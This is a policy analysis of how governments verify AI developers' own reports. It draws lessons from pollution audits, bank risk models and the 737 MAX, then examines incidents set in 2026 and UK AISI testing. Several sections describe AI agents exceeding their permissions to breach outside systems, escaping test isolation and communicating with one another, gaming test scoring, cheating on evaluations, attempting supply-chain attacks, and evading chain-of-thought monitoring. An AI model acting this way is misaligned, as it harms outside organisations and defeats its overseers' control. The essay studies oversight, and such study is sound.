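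*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year trial that the researchers ran with the regulator at 473 plants. About half the plants, picked at random, kept the existing system. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Staff from engineering colleges re-checked a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, arriving unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks, to measure the same pollutants at the same points. In the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees, depending on how closely their readings matched the re-checks.

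To measure false reporting under the old system, the researchers also sent the colleges to re-check a sample of the control plants, without warning the auditors. For particulates (soot and dust from boiler chimneys), auditors reported 93 per cent of control plants as within the legal limit, but the colleges found 59 per cent above it. Auditors placed 73 per cent of plants just under the limit, at 75 to 100 per cent of it, but the colleges found only 19 per cent in that range. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as compliant.

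The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked in both groups at once and reported more honestly on plants in the treatment group, so the improvement did not come from replacing bad auditors with good ones. The trial cannot separate the effects of random assignment, central payment and re-checks, because every plant in the treatment group got all three. But reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus had its own effect.

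Pollution also fell, and about six months after the last audits it was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average at plants in the treatment group than at those in the control group. Most of the fall was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. The regulator's penalties probably explain this pattern. It issued closure notices or cut off utilities in more than 70 per cent of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in less than 10 per cent of cases where the reading was under one and a half times the limit. Honest reports changed what plants did only where the regulator was likely to act on them. Duflo and colleagues put the cost of the reform at about $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300, though they call these figures far from definitive.

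Control auditors' readings were 0.30 standard deviations too low on average. On the 0-to-1 safety scale of the cheap talk example, that is a bias of about 0.09, small enough that deferring to the company would beat a crude in-house test. But deferring would have been a mistake in Gujarat, because the exaggeration was not constant and auditors reported much the same figure for clean and dirty plants. An AI regulator would therefore need to know how far developers' reports are off on average, and also whether it can still use them to tell more dangerous models from safer ones.

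The same conflict of interest exists in frontier AI. An outside evaluator who hopes to be invited back has a reason to be lenient. Any scheme for licensing AI auditors would have to decide who picks and pays them. A system card is even less independent, because the developer writes it.

Re-checking is harder to apply to AI. Anyone with the right instruments can sample the same chimney again, but OpenAI and Sequitur Research had no standard test to settle their disagreement over GPT-6.2 Astra's biological capabilities. Gujarat's plants also knew when the auditors were coming and could have run their filters harder that day. Unannounced re-checks avoid this problem at a plant, but a model that can recognise a test could still behave differently during one, unless the test looks like ordinary use.

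### German banks and their own risk models

Regulators make banks fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, called capital, so that the banks can absorb losses. Before 2007, the capital requirement for an unsecured corporate loan was the same no matter how risky the borrower was. The Basel II rules then let banks use their own models to estimate the probability that each borrower would default within a year. A lower estimate meant the bank needed less capital.

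Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, studied how this worked in Germany, where 45 of the 1,603 banks in their data applied to use their own models. These were the largest banks and accounted for about half the loans. Supervisors had to approve the models for each portfolio of loans before a bank could use them to set capital, and the process took years. In the meantime, the same bank reported estimates both for loans where they determined its capital and for loans where they did not. The second group shows how accurate the banks were when they had nothing to gain from a low figure.

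From 2008 to 2012, banks predicted an average default rate of 1.8 per cent on loans under approved models, but the actual rate was between 2.1 and 3.0 per cent a year. On loans whose models were still awaiting approval, they predicted 2.6 per cent and the actual rate was between 1.9 and 2.6 per cent. In an earlier version of their paper, Behn and colleagues put the understatement at 0.5 to 1 percentage points. The recession of those years cannot easily explain it, because banks did not underestimate defaults on the loans whose models were awaiting approval.

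The two groups of loans might have gone to different kinds of borrower, so Behn and colleagues also compared estimates for the same firm in the same year. When a firm borrowed from two banks, the estimate was 22 to 29 per cent lower at the bank whose capital requirement depended on it. Banks with less capital to spare also reported lower probabilities of default for the same firm.

Banks understated default rates most where doing so saved them the most money. Under the Basel formula, a small cut in the estimated rate reduces required capital most for the safest borrowers. The table divides the loans under approved models into four equal groups by predicted default rate.

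| Predicted default rate | Actual rate as a multiple of the prediction | Capital per €100 of unsecured lending, using predictions | The same, using actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Almost 10 | €1.90 | €6.10 |
| 0.1–0.4% | 4.5 | €3.90 | €7.80 |
| 0.4–1.1% | 2.7 | €6.70 | €9.40 |
| Above 1.1% | 1.2 | €13.50 | €14.30 |

With accurate predictions, the banks would have needed about €34.7 billion more capital for these loans, an increase of 76 per cent.

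Behn and colleagues do not allege outright fraud. A bank could get low estimates by giving little weight to bad news that is hard to quantify. A more innocent explanation is that a bank whose model is too optimistic about a firm tends to win that firm's business. But among the smaller set of loans with interest data, those under approved models carried an average rate of 8.8 per cent and the rest 7.9 per cent, so banks seem to have charged for risks that their reports left out.

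The supervisors had expertise and legal power and had examined the models themselves. But they did not see interest rates and assessed models one at a time, so they had too little data to detect a moderate bias. Banks also understated risk mainly on new loans. Supervisors would probably have noticed if banks had lowered their estimates when existing loans moved to the new system. Behn and colleagues cannot rule out regulatory capture, but the supervisors could have missed the problem without it.

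Of the three cases, this one is closest to a system card. In both, the company designs the measurement, and a favourable result spares it requirements such as extra safeguards. Unlike Gujarat's auditors, the banks preserved the ranking of risks, since actual defaults rise down the table along with predicted ones. A supervisor who knew the size of the bias could have corrected for much of it.

The study could measure the size of the bias because it could check whether borrowers defaulted within the year, across almost 238,000 loans under approved models. AI has few comparable outcomes. A developer's judgement that its model cannot help someone build a biological weapon may never be clearly tested, and the developer will probably replace the model within months. Other claims are easier to score. A regulator could have developers forecast how often attackers will get past a safeguard, or how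 often agents will exceed their permissions, and compare the forecasts with what happens after release. It could also look for an equivalent of the interest rate, such as other information that a developer relies on for its own decisions. For example, the limits a company places on its agents inside its own network might be better evidence of its confidence in them than the system card is.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

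A new airliner needs a certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) before it can carry passengers in the United States. Under a programme called Organization Designation Authorization, the FAA lets a manufacturer's own employees use its authority to make some of the findings needed for certification. At Boeing, a dedicated FAA office supervised these employees.

The FAA certified the 737 MAX in March 2017. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed all 346 people on board. Both involved the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilot. A fault in a single sensor could wrongly activate it.

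An international panel of regulators, including FAA and NASA representatives, reviewed the certification in 2019. It concluded that the FAA knew too little about what MCAS did, and was too little involved, to properly assess Boeing's plans for certifying it (AIN, *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report*, 2019). The panel also found that the FAA had assigned too few specialists and that Boeing had put "undue pressures" on some of the employees who held delegated authority (Insurance Journal, 2019). The documents Boeing submitted did not evaluate MCAS as "a complete and integrated function", the panel said (Reuters). Boeing had made the system more powerful during development, and the Transportation Department's inspector general later reported that key FAA certification engineers had not known about the change.

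The FAA therefore lacked both technical knowledge and access to information, and each gap made the other worse. With more specialists, the agency might have asked how the parts of MCAS worked together, but even a good engineer would not have requested the file on a change that nobody had mentioned.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) goes further and blames regulatory capture. Democratic staff wrote it after an 18-month investigation that collected about 600,000 pages of records. Committee Republicans called it partisan, according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. The charge of capture is open to dispute, but the international panel had already found that FAA staff knew too little about MCAS. Both Boeing and the FAA suggested that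 the certification had complied with the regulations. If so, the regulations allowed the FAA to approve a system it did not understand.

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about any system that can change an airliner's flight path without a pilot's command, and how that system can fail. The FAA can still delegate certification work to manufacturers, but it must approve each employee who does that work. It must also check a manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates findings on new critical features.

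These inquiries are weaker evidence than the other two studies about how often company reports are misleading, because they examined one disaster and did not compare it with aircraft that the FAA had certified in the same way without trouble. They do show how a regulator can review each part of a system and still miss how the whole will behave. The same could happen with an AI agent if one team tests the model, another tests its tools and a third tests the monitoring. A developer that gives a model new tools after an outside evaluation creates the same problem as the late change to MCAS.

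The FAA can refuse to certify an aircraft or ground it, but CAISI has no equivalent power over AI models. Aircraft also change slowly. The 737 MAX was the twelfth derivative of an airliner that the FAA first certified in 1967. Frontier AI changes too quickly for a certification process that takes years.

### The case for delegation

Defenders of delegation argue that the company knows its product best and that no government could afford to repeat all the company's work. Daniel Elwell, acting head of the FAA, told senators in March 2019 that ending delegation would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. He was defending his agency's methods, but it is hard to dispute that repeating all the work would be unaffordable. Flying had also become much safer over the previous two decades, while the FAA was delegating.

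The claim about knowledge is mostly right. The German banks' approved models predicted which borrowers would default slightly better than the models still awaiting approval, so the banks' expertise was real even though they understated the overall risk. But a company can misunderstand its own product. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, the MAX's chief project engineer approved MCAS without fully understanding it. This is a greater worry with frontier AI, because developers train their models instead of designing each function, and some of the models' behaviour surprises them.

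Repeating every test would be too expensive for AI as well, at least on a budget like CAISI's. But Gujarat achieved its large improvement by re-checking only a fifth of the auditors' readings, though it also changed who chose and paid the auditors. Once a developer has committed to its results, a government institute could likewise choose a few of the tests at random and repeat them.

Random re-checks would not have exposed the change to MCAS, because the relevant test was missing from the file. A regulator also has to identify the features that could do the most harm and examine those itself. The FAA did this after the crashes by appointing independent specialists to evaluate the redesigned software, according to its *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022). Choosing the right features in advance takes people who understand the system well enough to know where it might fail.

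Behn and colleagues conclude instead that simpler rules with less room for company judgement may work better than sophisticated ones that supervisors cannot enforce. For AI, that could mean replacing the tests each developer designs with a fixed set of government tests. But Behn and colleagues also doubt that risk models written by supervisors would have solved the problem in Germany, since banks would have adapted to those as well. AI developers could likewise train their models to pass a published test, so a government institute would have to keep some of its tests secret and replace them regularly.

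## How governments learned of the AI incidents of 2026

In 2026, AI agents reached outside systems during developers' tests. Government officials usually learned of these incidents from the developers, often weeks or months late. The FAA had the same problem with the 737 MAX, when it could not question a change that nobody had mentioned to it. The table lists the main cases, and a dash means there is no confirmed date or name.

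| Incident | Date | First found by | Developer knew | Government knew | Public knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face | 20 July | – | 16 July (attack), 21 July (OpenAI's role) |
| OpenAI agent enters Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | OpenAI | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September |
| Anthropic models breach three organisations | From April | – | – | – | 30 July |
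| Anthropic model files 20 US visa applications | May and August | Anthropic | – | By 9 October | By 9 October |
| Anthropic model sends Philadelphia police a false tip | July | Anthropic | Late September | Early October | By 9 October |
| Google DeepMind and Meta test incidents | – | – | – | – | By October |

The Hugging Face dates come mainly from OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), and those for the three breaches from Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Hoefer's *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026) describes the visa and police cases. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that on 9 October EU commissioner Henna Virkkunen named Google DeepMind and Meta among companies that had lost control of agents.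 Her remark does not establish when their incidents happened or who found them.

The table can include only disclosed incidents, and there are many more than six. OpenAI alone has told over 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. According to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*, companies disclosed some incidents only after independent researchers had discovered them. The number disclosed also depends on how hard developers look. OpenAI began its broad search after the Hugging Face attack, and the search goes back only to November 2025. A rise in reported incidents may therefore reflect more searching, and a developer with no reported incidents may have searched less.

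### The Medicare case

The Medicare case has the fullest record, because the Australian government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages on 23 November at a senator's request. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* sets out the timeline. On 18 June an internal OpenAI agent, which had been researching medical spending, gained access to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system, and retrieved non-public data. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, 84 days after the event. (In Australia it was already 19 June when the agent got in, so the gap there was 83 days.)

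For up to 55 of those days, OpenAI apparently did not know what its agent had done. It found out through a review of billions of past agent runs, then took at least 29 days to tell anyone in Australia. OpenAI said it had spent that time "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. If a law had given OpenAI 72 hours from 12 August to report the breach, the deadline would still have fallen 58 days after it happened, because a deadline that starts when the developer discovers an incident does not shorten the time before discovery.

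The government added its own delays. OpenAI had emailed a public address for reporting security problems, and staff first saw the message almost 36 hours later. On 15 September they confirmed the weakness, alerted the Australian Signals Directorate (the signals intelligence agency) and took the portal offline. The prime minister's office learned of it on 19 September, and Anthony Albanese told the public on 24 September. Meanwhile, Services Australia's security chief planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement.

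Australia's AI Safety Institute, launched earlier in the year, also heard only on 19 September. A member of the minister's staff had asked whether the agency had contacted the institute, adding that "we will get asked when they were advised". The security chief replied that he had concentrated on verifying the incident and limiting the damage. That was a sensible first priority, but his staff were better placed to establish what had happened to the portal than to work out why a model had carried on after the portal refused it. The second question was one for the institute, but the government did not consult it for nine days.

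Services Australia probably would not have found the breach on its own. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October that it "might not have been discovered" without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. The agency had logs of the activity on its own system, so this was partly a failure to monitor an old portal, which better reporting by OpenAI would not have corrected.

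Once the agency knew where to look, it could check much of OpenAI's account. Its own testers helped confirm the weakness, and its staff searched the logs for anything the agent had done that OpenAI had left out of its email. The signals agency also questioned OpenAI directly. But the logs could not show what instructions the agent had received, when OpenAI first learned of the breach, or which other sites its agents had visited.

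When Albanese announced the breach, he said OpenAI's agents might also have visited three other websites, and his deputy said access to those appeared normal, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. By the hearing, the count had risen to at least five federal and state websites, and some of the data was non-public.

### What the parliamentary inquiry could establish

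OpenAI apologized at the hearing. Kwon said the company had wanted to understand the facts before contacting anyone, but now accepted that it should give notice even with partial information. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) notes that Sam Altman declined to appear, though Kwon was senior enough to answer for the company.

The committee could not have repeated OpenAI's search. The company was spending more than $500,000 a day to review about 50 petabytes of data, using its own AI models and around 7,000 processors. CAISI's annual appropriation would pay for 20 days of that work. A public body with enough money would still need OpenAI's data and a reliable way to recognise an incident in it.

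Anthropic's head of safeguards told the same hearing that the company had found no unauthorised contact with Australian government systems, "and we have looked". Members had no obvious way to test this claim. They could have asked which models and dates the search covered, and how many known incidents it had detected in a trial run.

The most detailed evidence came seven weeks later from the government's files. They show minute by minute how officials handled the email, but contain much less about what happened inside OpenAI between June and September. Australia is considering mandatory reporting of AI-related cybersecurity incidents, and both companies told the committee they would welcome it.

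### When the victim finds out first

A victim can sometimes detect an attack before the AI's developer does. On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that it had been attacked, four days before OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible. A government could have learned of the attack from the announcement, but establishing the cause presumably required OpenAI's records.

Of these cases, this one also had the best outside check. On 26 August, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published reports alongside OpenAI's own. METR found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated were communicating with one another, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. It concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored. These findings point to a failure of isolation across many agents and a problem with how the test rewarded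 them, both of which a regulator could have missed if it knew only that an agent had escaped.

The reviews came five weeks after OpenAI acknowledged its role. METR described its investigation as brief, and a reviewer who works from a company's records can't easily prove they are complete. Still, a government with technical staff could compare the three reports and ask OpenAI about any differences. Checking the company's account this way would take much less work than repeating the investigation.

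In Anthropic's visa and police cases, the State Department had 20 incomplete applications in its files, and Philadelphia's police had the tip in theirs. Either might have noticed something wrong, but neither could easily have traced it to a model being tested. The police complained of a delay of about two months, most of which passed before Anthropic itself noticed the incident, as in Australia.

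System cards would not have filled this gap, because developers publish them only when they release a model, so the cards give no timely warning of what it did during training or testing. Officials also could not treat a missing report as a sign of trouble, because they did not know which test runs should have produced one.

### Voluntary reporting in the United States

As of early December 2026, no binding federal rule in the United States required developers to report such incidents. The White House's Super Intelligence Force, set up in October, said that developers had to disclose them immediately and called this a matter of national security. But UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, relaying Anadolu Agency and Axios, notes that the announcement specified no penalty and no way of monitoring compliance. The task force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate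 "delayed notification". *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that they discussed no new laws or rules at the task force's first formal meeting.

The next day, CAISI, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026), which sets out ten voluntary practices, including notifying the government. It defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's limits or human oversight. Hoefer explains that an incident can count even if it affects nobody outside the company. The guidance also covers near misses, and these could show officials which safeguards often come close to failing.

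This definition fits the Medicare and visa cases well. It excludes actions that an attacker directed, for example through prompt injection, so applying it takes some technical judgement. Someone has to establish why the agent acted as it did, and the developer will usually have the evidence.

Hoefer also points out that a candid report could help a plaintiff or prosecutor prove what a company knew and when. In November the task force discussed legal relief to encourage disclosure, but accounts differ on who would benefit. CNA describes options for critical infrastructure providers, and Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* describes relief for companies whose defences AI overwhelms. A Bloomberg report relayed by the Egyptian newspaper Shorouk says the aim was to get AI companies to report, with limits on liability for 12 months.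 Only the last version would give developers much more reason to report.

Other voluntary commitments have firmer dates. The companies that signed the White House accord in September agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December and to set minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that the task force is also considering mandatory reporting. The task force's 120 days end in mid-February if they began with its first formal meeting.

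### State laws and federal bills

California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents since January 2026. Tam reports in *United States* that New York's law takes effect in January 2027 and that Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. As passed in 2025, California's law gives developers 15 days to report most critical incidents to the state. But its definition of a critical incident focuses on death, injury and catastrophic risk, so the breach of a statistics portal might not count. Even if a developer did report such a breach to California, the report might not reach Services Australia.

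Several federal bills would go further, including the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers to report incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days, with penalties of up to $2 million a day. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI acknowledged its role in the Hugging Face attack. Yet Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill covers only systems offered to third parties and excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". The attack began inside a test and involved an unreleased model, so the bill would probably not have covered it. The testing exclusion may be deliberate, since companies need to provoke bad behaviour in tests without reporting every result. A better rule would exempt only incidents that stay inside the test.

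Anthropic has circulated a draft bill. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), developers would report major incidents to the Commerce Department, and registered outside evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent serious risk. The evaluators' duty is useful because it would give the government a second source of information. However, the bill would override some state laws on incident reporting.

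Representative Lori Trahan is revising another bill, the FRONTIER Act, to expand incident reporting. More than two dozen House members have joined a caucus that plans to assess the causes of AI incidents for Congress. Lau and colleagues report that the caucus will draw on members' contacts in industry, government and the intelligence services. These contacts could get Congress answers quickly, but they do not oblige companies to answer fully.

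### What the EU can demand

The EU has stronger powers on paper. Developers of the highest-risk general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the AI Office, and on 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce the rules for these models. A legal article on Mondaq describes the two main tools. Article 91 of the AI Act lets the Commission demand documents and other information to check whether a developer is complying. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and warn of possible fines. Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model if that information is insufficient.

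A developer that ignores a request or gives a misleading answer can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover. Article 91 therefore gives the AI Office access to records, but its staff must know what to ask for. Article 92 would let them check the answers if they or their contractors can run the tests.

It is less clear whether the Act covers incidents during testing. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that lawyers disagree, and some argue that the Act applies only to models already on the market. A Commission official told journalists that the EU would not apply the rules to testing, but would apply them if a model escaped and affected the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. On that reading, the Commission could not use the rules to inspect a weak test environment until a model had escaped from it and affected the EU market.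 A court might also reject that reading.

### The first requests for information

Mondaq says the AI Office sent its first requests for information on 29 August, but Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, says 24 August. The 24th is much more likely. Mätzler's firm represents model providers in dealings with the AI Office, and he quotes the heading on the requests, "Simple request for information". The 24th was also a Monday, and the 29th was a Saturday.

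One set of requests covered security, external evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training data. Although these were "simple" requests, the Commission can fine the recipients for ignoring them because they provide general-purpose models. Nobody has to answer a simple request about certain AI systems, according to Mondaq.

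The Commission did not name the recipients at first, but in October Virkkunen confirmed that they included OpenAI and Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a blog post relaying Euronews, says that the requests concerned the summer's incidents and that the AI Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. The subjects Virkkunen listed match those of the August requests, so the October statement was probably about those requests and not a second round.

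The Commission sent specific questions about the incidents on 6 November, 108 days after OpenAI acknowledged its part in the Hugging Face attack. By then both companies had answered the first requests, and the AI Office was analysing their replies. The Commission now asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked for information on reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

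In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen explained the delay by saying that the companies had filed incident reports, but the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing. A regulator with the legal power to demand information cannot obtain what a developer has not found, though it could require the developer to explain how it searched.

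The AI Office also has a whistleblower channel, which may bring in cases that a company knows about but has not reported. Virkkunen has said that a formal investigation is possible. In late November, campaigners, researchers and two members of the European Parliament urged EU leaders to go beyond requests, using evaluations, fines and removal from the market if necessary. Their letter complained that the Act's most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify them. The AI Office will need its own evaluations to find out whether a company's answers are true, since further questions can only test whether they are consistent.

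## What government testers found and whether it changed decisions

UK AISI already runs the kind of tests that the EU AI Office would need to check a company's answers. It published results in April 2026 for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had held back from general release because of its skill at hacking, and in September for GPT-6 Astra. CAISI also tested new models, but most of its findings are not public.

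### Claude Mythos Preview

UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (2026) describes two kinds of test. In capture-the-flag challenges, a model has to break into a small system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73 per cent of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. In a cyber range, a simulated network, the model has to chain many steps together. UK AISI's range, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps, which UK AISI thinks would take a person 20 hours in total. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, and did so in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

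With only ten attempts, three successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent. A month later, UK AISI tested a newer version of the model, which finished the range in six of ten attempts (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). The rise from three to six could easily be chance, but the newer version was also the first model to finish a second range, "Cooling Tower", which it did in three of ten attempts.

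These results could overstate or understate how well the model would do in a real attack. UK AISI stopped each attempt at 100 million tokens, when the model was still improving, so an attacker who could afford more tokens might do better. But the ranges had no human defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. UK AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access, but it could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

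Commentators drew different conclusions from the same results. Willison (2026), in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, thought they supported Anthropic's claims about the model. Quinn, in *Is Mythos as Dangerous as Anthropic Claims?*, thought it was too early to tell. Both views are reasonable, because UK AISI confirmed that the model was a clear advance but did not settle the question that matters most to an organisation with good security.

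The tests also provided comparisons that Anthropic could not easily supply. UK AISI has run the same kinds of cyber test since 2023, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment what really happened and why it matters*, so it could compare Mythos with earlier systems on equal terms. It could also compare models from rival companies. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon became the second model to complete one of the ranges. A government that had read only Anthropic's account might have thought that only Anthropic's model could do this.

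### GPT-6 Astra

Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, UK AISI examined whether people could still monitor the model by reading its chain of thought. A model that can solve hard problems without writing out its reasoning gives a monitor less to read. UK AISI estimated that, without written reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol had a 50% chance of solving competition maths problems that take people 3.6 minutes. For Astra, the figure was 30.9 minutes, although it may have seen some of the problems in training.

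OpenAI had found the same trend in its own tests, and it included UK AISI's results in the system card. The two sets of tests gave conflicting results on whether the model stays within its task. The table gives the result for Sol first, then for Astra.

| Question | OpenAI's tests | UK AISI's tests |
|---|---|---|
| How often can the model control its written reasoning when told to? | 16.1%, then 60.9% (medium-length reasoning) | 48%, then 93% |
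| How often does it attack systems outside its task? | 59.6%, then 0% (attempts on a planted target) | 6.3%, then 29.2% (completed attacks in a simulation) |

In OpenAI's version of the second test, the model worked on very difficult hacking problems and could cheat by breaking into a storage system planted as bait. Sol often tried to do so, but Astra never did. UK AISI gave the models a chance to carry out a simulated supply-chain attack, in which an attacker plants malicious code in software that other people rely on. It reported on 28 September that Astra did this more often than OpenAI's earlier models. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) gives percentages that would fit 3 attacks by Sol and 14 by Astra in 48 runs each, or the same proportions in a larger trial. Even with 48 runs each, the difference would be unlikely to be due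 to chance.

UK AISI tested a pre-release version with OpenAI's cyber classifiers (filters that block dangerous requests) switched off. The missing classifiers do not explain why the results disagreed, because OpenAI also ran its test without its usual cyber safeguards. Perhaps OpenAI had worked hardest on preventing the kind of failure that led to the Hugging Face attack, and the improvement did not fully carry over to a different opportunity for the model to misbehave. An official who had only OpenAI's result would have thought the problem was solved.

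OpenAI claims that Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* gives the counts as 34 for Astra and 73 for Sol, across 54,218 tasks. If the flags were independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio is about 0.31 to 0.70, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance alone. But UK AISI's result adds to the doubt about whether the improvement extends beyond OpenAI's own tasks.

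OpenAI's service gives outside users summaries of the model's reasoning. UK AISI also found that up to 80 per cent of these summaries were missing from long simulated cyberattacks. OpenAI's internal monitors read the full reasoning, so its staff may have had less reason to notice. A company or public body that relied on the summaries to monitor Astra would have had large gaps in its monitoring.

### An accident in the institute's own tests

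UK AISI's staff also caused an incident of the kind they were meant to help prevent. They ran one cyber challenge 122 times with several models, and in ten of those runs an agent acted against real people and organisations on the live internet. UK AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to slip harmful code into open-source software and invented online identities to get it approved. UK AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

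According to OpenAI, UK AISI had told the agents which simulated networks they could attack and had named some systems as off limits. It had also given them live internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would, but had not specified how they could use it. UK AISI itself lists this as a possible cause.

The incident weakens the idea that public testers are a safe alternative to developers' own testers. Realistic tests of a dangerous capability carry some of the same risks whoever runs them, and an institute needs security engineers as well as people who understand models. To its credit, UK AISI disclosed the incident itself and later published an investigation into why Mythos 5 had acted as it did.

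### What access depends on

UK AISI describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary collaboration, and it also has agreements with Google DeepMind and Microsoft. CAISI is supposed to establish similar agreements with American companies, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. A developer that disliked an institute's findings could give it less access next time. Gujarat's auditors had the same problem with the plants that hired them.

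OpenAI says that UK AISI had a "limited amount of testing time" with Astra and that this limited the depth of its analysis, but doesn't say how many days it had. UK AISI did not manage to test how Astra's abilities affect monitoring when the model works as an agent, which is how many customers would use it. It therefore made no claim about whether monitoring would work overall, and OpenAI released the model anyway.

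Testers' access varies. UK AISI could read at least some of Astra's raw reasoning, and one of its teams has attacked the internal monitors that frontier companies use on their own models. But more access does not guarantee a realistic test. In an April experiment, an agent that UK AISI had placed in a sealed test environment worked out the institute's name and identified one of its staff. In July, UK AISI also reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so a high score may partly reflect shortcuts.

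UK AISI publishes many of its results under its own name, and others appear in developers' system cards. In the US, the decision about sharing results has moved towards the security agencies. An executive order of 2 June directed the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of advanced models. The director of the NSA decides when to share the assessments with developers and researchers, according to a letter from Senator Ted Budd (2026).

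These differences may help explain a claim in Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. It says that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's card for Mythos and Fable each list several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. The Astra card fits this pattern only partly. It has a separate section on UK AISI's monitoring tests, but these measured the model's capabilities and did not look for holes in its safeguards. For outside tests of biology, cybersecurity and resistance to misuse, OpenAI credits private organisations and does not mention CAISI.

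Transformer treats the contrast as evidence that UK AISI, which has far more money and people, is better at this work. But a system card contains only what the developer chooses to report. CAISI could have found weaknesses that the company fixed without disclosing or that officials classified, and Transformer describes its staff as some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. The cards are therefore stronger evidence that CAISI's findings don't reach the public than that CAISI found nothing.

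### The June restrictions on Anthropic's models

In mid-June the US government limited access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 to citizens, and Anthropic suspended Fable 5, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*. This was among the strongest actions any government had taken against a frontier model. The government had its own testers available, and the Commerce Department, which contains CAISI, formally made the decision under its export control powers.

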